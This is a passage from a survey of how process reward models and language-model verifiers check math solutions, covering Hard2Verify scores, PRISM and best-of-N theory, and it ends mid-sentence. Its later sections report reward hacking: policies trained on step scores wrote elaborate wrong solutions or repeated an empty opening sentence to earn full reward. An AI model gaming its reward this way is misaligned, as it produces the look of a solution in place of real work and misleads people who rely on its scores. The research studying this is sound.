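Pandit and colleagues tested 29 scorers, both process reward models and language models prompted to check a solution. They measured how well each scorer labeled individual steps, judged the whole solution, and located the first error. The last three columns below give balanced F1.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Step labels | Whole solution | First error |
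|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

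All of these scorers accept most correct steps. They differ mainly in the share of flawed steps they reject, from 78.7% for GPT-5 to 10.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model had scored a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on the same task in Hard2Verify it located the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of Qwen's two PRMs, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Its results also fit the earlier calculation about long solutions. It accepts 89.5% of correct steps but only 55.6% of error-free solutions, and it rejects 78.0% of flawed solutions but locates the first error in only 28.0% of them. These rates are rough because the test sample was probably small. Hard2Verify used 100 of its 200 solutions to set the PRMs' thresholds, and this PRM's percentages are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, only 18 of them error-free.

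GPT-5 also judges whole solutions better than it locates errors. Its score for locating the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the researchers had it label every step and used the first step it rejected, instead of asking for the first error directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, dropped from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suspect that labelling every step forces a closer look, which helps only models that are good enough at checking steps. Even with this method, GPT-5 correctly located the first error in only about 68% of flawed solutions, though it rejected 94% of them.

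A verifier can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) measures this with a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether a verifier's stated reasons agree with those of experts. When rejections counted only if the reasons were sound, the average share of flawed proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points. On that stricter measure, gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but rejected only 32.0% of flawed ones.

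### A proof with a missing case

Pandit and colleagues looked at steps that Seed-OSS-36B accepted but the annotators rejected, to see what kinds of error the model misses. One comes from Claude Sonnet 4's solution to a 2024 IMO shortlist problem, which asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers.

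To prove this, write α = m + β, where m is an integer and 0 ≤ β < 1. The smallest values of n already rule out a lot:

- For n = 2, the sum is 3m + ⌊2β⌋, which must be even. So β is below 1/2 if m is even, and at least 1/2 if m is odd.
- For n = 3, the sum is 6m + ⌊2β⌋ + ⌊3β⌋, which must be a multiple of 3. So β is below 1/3 if m is even, and at least 2/3 if m is odd.

Apart from the even integers, this leaves two cases for the proof to eliminate. Either m is even and 0 < β < 1/3, or m is odd and 2/3 ≤ β < 1. The step from Claude Sonnet 4 covers only odd m, so it omits numbers such as α = 2.2. That number passes the test for n = 2, 3 and 4 but fails at n = 5, where the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 11 = 31, so the claim is true for 2.2, but the proof doesn't show this.

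The annotators marked the step as incomplete. They also objected to its use of Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of α, 2α, 3α and so on spread out when α is irrational. The proof cited the theorem without specifying the estimate it needed or how to choose n.

An omission like this is hard to catch by checking whether each written claim is true. The verifier has to work out which cases a complete proof needs and check that the text covers them.

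### Longer checks and repeated checks

Pandit and colleagues tried using more computing time for verification, both by letting a model reason for longer and by combining the results of several short checks. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised the step-level balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 also improved, but by less.

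Hard2Verify tested repeated checks by sampling short checks from gpt-oss-20B and deciding each step by a majority vote over 4 to 16 of them. This was barely better than a single short check. The paper attributes the result to the need to check steps in sequence, so that time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments.

Majority voting also usually misses a flaw that most individual checks miss. If a short check catches a particular flaw 30% of the time, a majority of 15 independent checks catches it only about 5% of the time. Rejecting the step if any of the 15 checks objects would catch the flaw more than 99% of the time. But if each check also wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, that rule rejects about 26% of sound steps.

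In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) applied the any-objection rule to Hard2Verify with up to eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini. This method found around 90% of the flawed steps, but adding runs tends to add false alarms. To limit these, they had the model rewrite each proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked the modules separately. This caught about as many errors as checking the original text, with fewer false alarms per proof. They had expected shorter inputs to help because language models often do worse as their input gets longer.

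Voting did help in a comparison described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), where gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions from Hard2Verify. With false rejections limited to 5% of valid solutions, a single judge rejected 54.4% of the flawed ones and a vote over 16 samples rejected 69.2%. That limit allows only one false rejection, because the comparison includes 37 valid solutions, fewer than the 42 implied by the 2025 results. Whether voting helps seems to depend on the model, the task and how many votes are needed to reject a solution.

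### Is checking easier than solving?

The three models that wrote the solutions also checked them, including their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Gemini's familiarity with its own style can't fully explain why it missed more of its own errors, because GPT-5 also had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's solutions. Errors in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, were the easiest for all three models to catch.

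Pandit and colleagues then compared how well each model solves problems with how well it checks its own solutions. For each solution, they measured solving by the share of steps that the annotators marked correct, and checking by the share of steps where the model's label matched the annotators'. The checking score was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as capable as the strongest solvers.

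The comparison favours checking, however. The verification rate is a plain accuracy, so a verifier that accepts every step matches the solve rate without any real checking. If s is the share of correct steps,

verification rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR.

Annotators marked 58% of the steps in Hard2Verify as correct, so a verifier that accepts every step agrees with them 58% of the time. A verifier that accepts 97.5% of the correct steps, as Claude Sonnet 4 does, exceeds that score if it rejects just 3.5% of the flawed ones. GPT-4.1 agrees with the annotators on 63% of steps, although it misses 86% of the flawed ones.

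The result suggests that, on most problems, these three models label the steps of their own solutions better than they would by accepting every step. It doesn't show that a model can catch most of its own mistakes, or that a weak model can reliably check a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4 struggled to find errors in the solutions of the two stronger models. The ranking of verifiers roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, so the researchers suggest that a verifier needs some baseline of solving ability. That ability may not be enough, since *AdvancedMathBench* reports that models with stronger general reasoning aren't necessarily better at checking proofs.

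### Scores of newer models

In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues published scores for four newer commercial models to compare with small verifiers they had trained with the help of a proof assistant. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy on whole solutions | ProcessBench, average F1 | PRMBench, first-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
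| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 84.9 | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 84.5 | 47.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 84.7 | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 79.8 | 47.1% |

On Hard2Verify, all four have lower balanced accuracy than the 89.7% GPT-5 got in 2025. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the prompts and settings differ. The 2025 study allowed 32,000 tokens (word fragments) from the start, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave the Claude models 16,000, or 32,000 when a response was cut off or refused. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. The benchmark also has only 42 error-free solutions, so changing the verdict on one moves balanced accuracy by 1.2 points.

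Even the best of the newer models still has an average error rate of 14%, so the scores don't show that they have solved the task. Models also get credit for rejecting a flawed solution because of the wrong step, so the scores don't measure how well they locate errors in frontier proofs.

On ProcessBench, the four models score below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024, though again with a different prompt. What counts as a wrong step may matter here too. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so a stricter verifier will flag some steps too early. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this lowered their own verifier's score, but they haven't tested this directly.

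The PRMBench figures measure how often a model finds the first error, so they aren't comparable with the best models' 68.8 on that benchmark's usual metric. They also differ little between strong and weak models. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters found the first error 42.5% of the time, only about five points behind the commercial models, although it scored just 37.1% on Hard2Verify. This may be partly because PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors. About 12% of its cases test for them, and a model asked whether each step is correct can rightly accept a step that is only unnecessary.

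## False acceptance and best-of-N selection: PRISM

A scorer can accept wrong steps or reject correct ones. In June 2026, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argued that accepting wrong steps does far more harm. It starts from results on PRMBench, the benchmark of deliberately inserted errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-PRM-7B), the smaller of the Qwen team's two PRMs, accepts 95.4% of correct steps there but rejects only 30.7% of wrong ones.

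GenPRM-7B, a generative verifier, is more likely to reject a correct step than to accept a wrong one. It rejects 73.9% of wrong steps but accepts only about 52% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is 63%, the same as that of Qwen-PRM-7B, so the two are about equally good at telling correct steps from wrong ones, though they err in opposite directions.

Some of the steps that PRMBench labels wrong are only redundant, and Song and colleagues treat circular reasoning as a form of redundancy. By their statistics, these two categories make up about 27% of the benchmark's wrong steps. But even if Qwen-PRM-7B accepted all of these, it would reject only about 42% of the other wrong steps, so PRMBench's definition of an error can't explain most of the model's leniency.

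### Where the leniency might come from

The paper attributes the problem to the training data and the way developers train on it. In PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are. The gap arises because Lightman and colleagues mostly labeled solutions with wrong answers, and labeled each solution only up to its first error. A solution that goes wrong at step 8 therefore adds seven correct steps and one wrong one.

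The real imbalance is probably larger, because many of the other 26.9% of steps must be ones that labellers marked neutral. If all of them were wrong, the dataset would contain about 215,000 wrong steps in 75,000 solutions, but nearly all of those solutions have at most one labelled error.

Developers usually train PRMs with cross-entropy loss, which treats each step separately. If the PRM gives a step the score s, the loss is −log s when the step is correct and −log(1 − s) when it is wrong. Suppose a PRM can't tell correct steps from wrong ones at all. Its average loss on data with the PRM800K proportions is

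−0.731 log s − 0.269 log(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM would accept every step. A PRM that can recognise some errors would still give high scores to the wrong steps it can't recognise.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit Qwen-PRM-7B very well. Zhang and colleagues trained that model on their own filtered automatic labels, not on PRM800K. Those labels may lean the same way, since the team used the most lenient rule for marking a step wrong and dropped every step after the first wrong one. But the percentages for PRM800K don't measure whether they do.

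An experiment in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* also casts doubt on the idea that skewed labels are the main cause. The researchers trained Qwen-PRM-7B further on matched pairs of correct and wrong steps, which removes the imbalance. With cross-entropy, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. With a loss that compares the two steps in each pair, it fell to 61.8% on the same data. Balanced labels alone did little here, though a short round of extra training may not undo what a model learned from a much larger dataset.

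### The limit on best-of-N

The paper bases its case against false acceptance on a theorem about best-of-N selection. Suppose each solution a policy writes is correct with probability p. The scorer either accepts or rejects each solution, accepting a flawed one with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejecting a correct one with probability b (the false-negative rate). Best-of-N then picks at random among the accepted solutions, or among all N if the scorer accepts none.

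A given solution is right and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and flawed and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The total chance of acceptance is therefore

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The chance that the scorer accepts at least one of N independent solutions is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. From then on, the pick is just a random accepted solution, and the chance that it is right is

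p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

N does not appear in this formula because drawing more samples increases the number of right solutions and accepted flawed ones in the same proportion.

On a hard problem where p = 0.2, a scorer that never rejects a right solution has a limit of 83% if it accepts 5% of flawed solutions. The limit falls to 35% if it accepts 47% of them, and to 27% if it accepts 69%, barely better than the 20% from a random pick. With four samples, the most lenient scorer (69%) is already almost at its limit, at 26.5%. The strictest (5%) picks a right solution 56% of the time with four samples and 82% with sixteen.

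On PRMBench, PRISM, the paper's improved scorer, accepts 47% of wrong steps, and the original Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 69%. The theorem, however, concerns whole solutions. A scorer's error rates on solutions depend on how many steps they have, how many of those are wrong and how the developer combines the step scores, so these limits illustrate the theorem but don't predict how either PRM would perform.

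Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − b gives a rough way to connect the two levels:

limit = p / [p + (1 − p) × a / (1 − b)].

Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters. Under the assumptions of the earlier 30-step example (every step must pass, errors are independent and a flawed solution has one wrong step), that ratio is the same for solutions as for steps. Qwen-PRM-7B's two step rates therefore give a limit of about 26% at any length. If each flawed solution had three wrong steps, each with its own chance of being caught, the limit would rise to 39%.

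### What false rejections cost

The researchers conclude that false positives cap performance, while false negatives only slow the search. They prove this for two special cases, one with no false negatives and one with no false positives. When there are no false positives (a = 0), every accepted solution is right, so the scorer only has to accept one. With p = 0.2 and b = 0.3, best-of-16 then picks a right solution about 92% of the time, compared with 97% when b = 0, and more samples close the gap.

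When a is above zero, false negatives also lower the limit. With p = 0.2 and a = b = 0.3, the limit is 37%, compared with 45% when b = 0. Rejecting correct solutions gives flawed ones a larger share of the accepted pool, and sampling more doesn't change that share. The general formula in the paper's proof includes b, but the stated conclusion omits it.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. For any scorer that is better than chance, lowering the false-positive rate a raises the limit more than lowering the false-negative rate b by the same amount. If the limit starts at 37%, cutting a from 0.3 to 0.2 raises it to 47%, while cutting b by 0.1 raises it to 40%.

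The theorem also assumes that a scorer rejects right solutions at random. But a scorer might always reject geometry proofs that use complex numbers, because its training data contained few of them. On a problem where the policy's only right solutions use that method, b is 1, and drawing more samples doesn't help. On other problems, best-of-N might still pick right solutions, but never ones that use complex numbers. If a developer used the same scorer in reinforcement learning, the policy would probably stop using the method, even though it is valid.

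### Training on pairs of steps

PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling) trains a PRM to rank steps instead of judging each one separately. Each training example contains a problem, the steps written so far, one right next step and one wrong one. If the PRM gives the two candidates scores r₊ and r₋, the loss is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The pairwise loss falls as the right step's score rises further above the wrong step's, whatever the level of the two scores. If the PRM gives 0.85 to the right step and 0.80 to the wrong one, cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 hard toward zero, while the pairwise loss only widens the gap. The researchers argue that pushing that hard can damage the scorer, because a subtly wrong step shares most of its content with a right one.

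They justify this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the optimal policy, the relative probability of two next steps depends on their starting probabilities and the difference between their scores, so adding 0.1 to both scores doesn't change it.

That argument applies to choosing between two continuations of the same text. Best-of-N compares complete solutions, which may differ from the first line onward, so the absolute scores matter again. The pairwise loss doesn't prevent a PRM from ranking every pair correctly while still scoring all the steps in a flawed solution higher than those in a sound one.

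PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team used what it calls temporal lookahead, which treats a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. These steps are hard negatives because they concern the right problem and are often true. Adding them brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

The team then ordered the pairs from easy to hard, starting with those where the original PRM scored the right step much higher and ending with those where the lead was small. It discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because it considered them too hard to learn from reliably. Discarding them may have made training more stable, but they include the clearest cases of the fault that PRISM is meant to fix. The four rounds of the final training used 132,000 pairs.

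### Is a step wrong if it comes too early?

Consider a sound solution to n² + 9 = 6n, the problem from the first section:

1. Move everything to the left: n² − 6n + 9 = 0.
2. Factor the left side: (n − 3)² = 0.
3. So n = 3.

After step 1, lookahead can present step 2 as the right continuation and step 3 as a wrong one. But n = 3 follows from n² − 6n + 9 = 0, and many people would write it down directly. The researchers give a similar example and accept that the early step may be mathematically valid, but they call it an invalid continuation because it skips the simplifications that should come first.

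This can be a reasonable standard. A later step may use a variable that the solution hasn't defined yet, or rely on a lemma it hasn't proved. In an olympiad proof, a large jump can hide the whole difficulty, which is why the Hard2Verify annotators required sufficient justification. But a lookahead label records only that one particular solution took another step first, whether or not the jump is too large. A PRM trained on many such labels could learn to reject concise solutions, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to pad its own.

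The PRMBench results by category suggest that PRISM learned more about the order of steps than about their truth. Its score on circular logic rose from 55.0 to 66.0, and on missing prerequisites from 57.7 to 62.4. Its average over the four "soundness" categories, which cover false statements, contradictions, misapplied theorems and confident errors, stayed at 71.0. Lookahead can't account for all of the gain on circular logic, because training on the human-labelled pairs alone raised that score to 63.2.

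### What PRISM changed

The researchers tried parts of the method separately on Qwen-PRM-7B. All these figures come from PRMBench.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 95.4% |
| Human-labelled pairs, pairwise loss | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| Same, ordered by difficulty | 60.6% | 92.8% |
| Lookahead data, cross-entropy | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| PRISM (lookahead data, pairwise loss, ordered) | 47.1% | 87.3% |

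Ordering the human-labelled pairs made almost no difference. The lookahead data helped a lot with the pairwise loss but very little with cross-entropy, perhaps because cross-entropy requires the PRM to score a true statement as wrong, while the pairwise loss only requires it to score another step higher.

Balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. The paper also reports that PRISM has a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of thresholds, so a stricter threshold alone wouldn't explain the gain.

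PRISM still rejects substantially more correct steps than the original PRM. About 84% of the steps in PRMBench are correct, so for every 1,000 steps PRISM accepts about 35 fewer wrong ones and rejects about 68 more correct ones. Those rejections add up over a long solution. If every step must pass and errors are independent, a sound 13-step solution passes 54% of the time with the original PRM and 17% of the time with PRISM.

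On ProcessBench, PRISM shows little or no overall gain. On the OlympiadBench portion, it located the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6% for the original PRM, but accepted only 72.6% of error-free ones, down from 85.5%. The paper appears to have swapped the column labels for these two rates, judging by the figures Zhang and colleagues published for the original PRM, so the labels are switched here. The combined score on OlympiadBench fell from 66.7 to 64.8. It also fell on Omni-MATH, barely changed on MATH and rose slightly on GSM8K.

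The team then used PRISM to choose answers on 100 MATH problems, the 2024 AIME (an American competition) and a set of coding tasks. They report gains of up to 22% in guided beam search and up to 33% in best-of-N. The best-of-N gains were largest when the solutions came from a Llama model. The Qwen team had trained the original PRM on solutions from Qwen models, which write in a different style from Llama.

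These tests use a different selection rule from the theorem's. The program adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach each final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. A single overrated solution rarely wins under this rule, because it has to outscore whole groups of solutions. The tests also check only final answers, so they can't show whether PRISM favours sound arguments.

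Lastly, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy by reinforcement learning with each PRM as the source of reward. PRISM led to higher accuracy on three of six test sets:

| Test set | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the GSM8K gain is large. The MATH-500 difference is eight problems out of 500, and the AMC percentages are consistent with 3 and 8 right answers out of 83. The comparison omits the policy's accuracy before training, so it shows which reward led to the better policy but not whether either reward improved on the starting policy.

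### When reward-guided selection gets worse

The theorem implies that best-of-N with a better-than-chance scorer always beats a random pick and that more samples never hurt, but real scorers can do worse. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with a majority vote on questions of different difficulty. They sorted 500 MATH problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them in ten tries, then sampled 128 solutions to each and used an outcome reward model or a PRM, both developed by Skywork, to select one.

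| Selection method | Easiest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Hardest | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 98.8% | 98.8% | 80.4% | 49.2% | 5.3% | 65.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 99.4% | 92.8% | 69.6% | 58.5% | 17.3% | 67.8% |
| PRM | 88.3% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 53.8% | 21.8% | 62.2% |

Selecting solutions with the PRM improved accuracy on the hardest problems but reduced it on the easy ones. The policy solved each problem in the easiest group at least 90% of the time, so a solution picked at random should be correct roughly 90% of the time or more. The PRM's picks were correct 88.3% of the time.

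Li and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the policy solves them, which exaggerates the contrast between the PRM and majority voting. A vote will almost always succeed on problems the policy nearly always solves and almost always fail on those it nearly never solves. When they used the MATH dataset's own difficulty levels instead, the contrast was smaller but still there. The vote beat the PRM by 93% to 79% on the easiest level and lost by 37% to 46% on the hardest.

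On GSM8K, the PRM beat the vote overall, 87.8% to 83.2%, and lost only on the easiest questions, by 1.4 points. On 200 OlympiadBench problems, it matched or beat the vote at every level. This PRM is fairly weak, scoring 42.1 on ProcessBench compared with 73.5 for Qwen-PRM-7B, so a better one might lose by less on easy problems.

Drawing more solutions didn't help much either. The share of problems with at least one right solution kept rising, but best-of-N accuracy levelled off at around 30 samples. In one test with the outcome reward model, accuracy was 64% with 16 samples, 67% with 32, 66% with 64 and 63% with 128. As the number of samples grew, the selected answer changed from right to wrong more often, and it did so more with reward models than with a majority vote.

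This decline requires graded scores rather than yes-or-no judgments, because with graded scores a single wrong solution can score high enough to be selected over all the correct ones. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw began at a much larger number of samples.

Li and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring wrong solution to each problem and found that its final answer was usually rare, often appearing fewer than five times among all the samples. They suggest that reward models learn from a narrow range of solutions and misjudge unusual ones, which turn up more often as a policy writes more. Confirming this would also require knowing how often wrong solutions in general have rare answers. If most do, the top-scoring one will usually have a rare answer even if the reward model has no bias toward them.

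Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also lowered best-of-N accuracy. Majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct solution held steady except at high temperatures. Tree search, which explores many partial solutions, was most accurate with a moderate number of branches and few levels.

The researchers' remedy, CRISP, leaves the reward model unchanged. It draws a first batch of solutions and, if they all agree, returns that answer without using the reward model. Otherwise it groups the solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group, much like the voting rule in the PRISM tests. It then takes the opening steps of the best solutions in the leading groups, has the policy complete them in new ways, and repeats the process.

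Over five runs on MATH with the Skywork PRM, CRISP averaged 76.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for best-of-N and 71.4% for tree search. In a separate test, CRISP's accuracy fell from 78% to 75% without grouping, and to 72% without the reuse of opening steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling what the policy writes, and less from correcting the scores of rare answers. Grouping also requires solutions to have a final answer to compare, so it can't help choose between two proofs of the same theorem.

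## Training a model on step scores: the Berkeley experiments

A lenient scorer can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because over many updates the policy can drift toward whatever text the scorer rates highly. In March 2026, a team mostly from UC Berkeley tested training with step scores as the only reward.

### What the scores respond to

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to four reward models, including two of Skywork's PRMs, to see what the scores depended on. They deleted the question, swapped it for an unrelated one, changed its numbers or removed part of the solution. Deleting the question changed the scores least.

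They also measured how most of these changes affected best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of problems.

| What the scorer received | Skywork 7B PRM, best-of-16 | Llama outcome reward model, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Solution with an unrelated question | 64.7% | 24.0% |
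| Question and first half of the solution | 64.5% | 32.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a text is consistent, not whether it solves the problem. But deleting the question is a weak test of this, because a written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and states what it is looking for. Giving the scorers an unrelated question removed nearly all the benefit of selection, so they do use the question when they have one. A perfect scorer would lose the benefit too, because every solution would be wrong for that question.

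Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, asked whether scorers need the words in a solution. They had one copy of Llama-3-8B describe each step in words and another carry out the calculation. They then trained scorers on different parts of the resulting text and used each scorer to pick the best of five candidates at every step.

Llama solved 31.2% of MATH problems without a scorer, 38.6% with a scorer that read everything, and 39.6% with one that read only the equations. The difference between those two scorers wasn't statistically significant. With a scorer that read only the newest equation, Llama solved 37.5%, so including the earlier equations helped somewhat. A fourth scorer, which rated the verbal description of the next step before the calculation, gave no improvement (31.0%).

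This is a concern for proofs, where much of the argument is in words. The omitted case in Claude Sonnet 4's olympiad proof, for example, is a gap in the argument, not a wrong equation. But the fourth scorer had a harder task than the others because it wasn't shown the calculation and so couldn't catch arithmetic errors. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that scorers can't judge verbal reasoning. Ma and colleagues also found that their scorers tended to favour shorter solutions, though they didn't train a policy that could have exploited this.

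*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar test of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and Qwen-PRM-7B, the scorer that PRISM builds on. The Berkeley team had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, four that leave the reasoning intact and four that should lower the score. To score a whole solution, they used the last step's score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen, which looks for the first error.

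| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Rewording barely changes either score, as it should. Qwen's score drops sharply when the numbers in the question no longer match those in the solution, but much less when the whole question is about something else. Perhaps Qwen's PRM penalizes direct contradictions and otherwise scores the solution without regard to the question, which would fit the conclusion of Xu and colleagues.

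Skywork's smaller drops don't necessarily mean it is the weaker scorer. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a score can't fall by more than its starting value, and Skywork's may have started lower.

The paper's text and its table are also hard to reconcile. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises an unrelated question, with drops peaking near 0.8, while Qwen largely misses the mismatch. In the table, however, Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's drops average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of them can be 0.8 or larger. It is therefore unclear which PRM better detects an unrelated question. One caption also says that Qwen misses false assumptions, although its average drop there is 0.78.

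### Two training runs

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In one run the reward came only from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, and in the other it came only from Qwen-PRM-7B. The team tracked the accuracy of the final answers but did not reward it.

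In the Skywork run, the policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were still wrong. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3–4%, or about one of the 30 AIME problems set each year.

In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error for the PRM to detect.

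The team wanted to know how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's and 0.472 for the reworded ones.

Total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

Gain lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

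Share due to style = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The paper calls the other 57% the content component, but this doesn't mean the reasoning improved. A solution can keep a high score after rewording because it has many steps or a confident conclusion, even if the mathematics is wrong. The 43% is also a rough estimate. Rewording may leave some of the rewarded style in place, which would make the true share higher. It may also slightly lower any solution's score, and the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the original policy to check this.

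In the earlier test, rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. That test used a larger Skywork PRM, which may explain part of the difference. Its solutions also came from models that had not trained against the scorer. A scorer can be insensitive to ordinary differences in wording and still overrate an unusual style, and training against the scorer can lead a model to that style.

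### Why training finds the faults

The standard result behind PRISM's pairwise loss also explains why training finds faults in a scorer. It concerns training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the starting policy gives output y the probability π₀(y), the trained policy gives it π(y), and the scorer gives it r(y). Training then maximises

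Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

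If y is a single next step, its probability grows with exp(r/β) in the same way. The formula has no term for whether the step is correct. With β = 0.1, if one step scores 0.6 higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases about 400-fold.

Suppose a policy produces four kinds of output on a hard problem. The table shows how often the policy writes each kind before training, and how often the best possible policy would write it under a stronger and a weaker penalty.

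| Output | Score | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wrong attempt | 0.2 | 89.89% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Elaborate wrong attempt | 0.8 | 10% | 94.6% | 4.1% |
| Correct solution | 0.9 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Empty opening sentence | 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 89.9% |

With the stronger penalty, elaborate wrong attempts come to dominate even though correct solutions score higher, because correct solutions were so rare to begin with. With the weaker penalty, the highest-scoring output dominates almost regardless of how rare it was. The numbers here are made up, but the two Berkeley runs resemble these two columns.

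The formula describes where training would end up, given enough time. In practice the policy learns only from the outputs it samples, so a fault that no sampled output exploits does no harm. But training generates a great many outputs, and once one exploits a fault, each update makes similar outputs more common.

Researchers at OpenAI had measured this effect years earlier on general instructions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a policy against the smaller ones. As training went on, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

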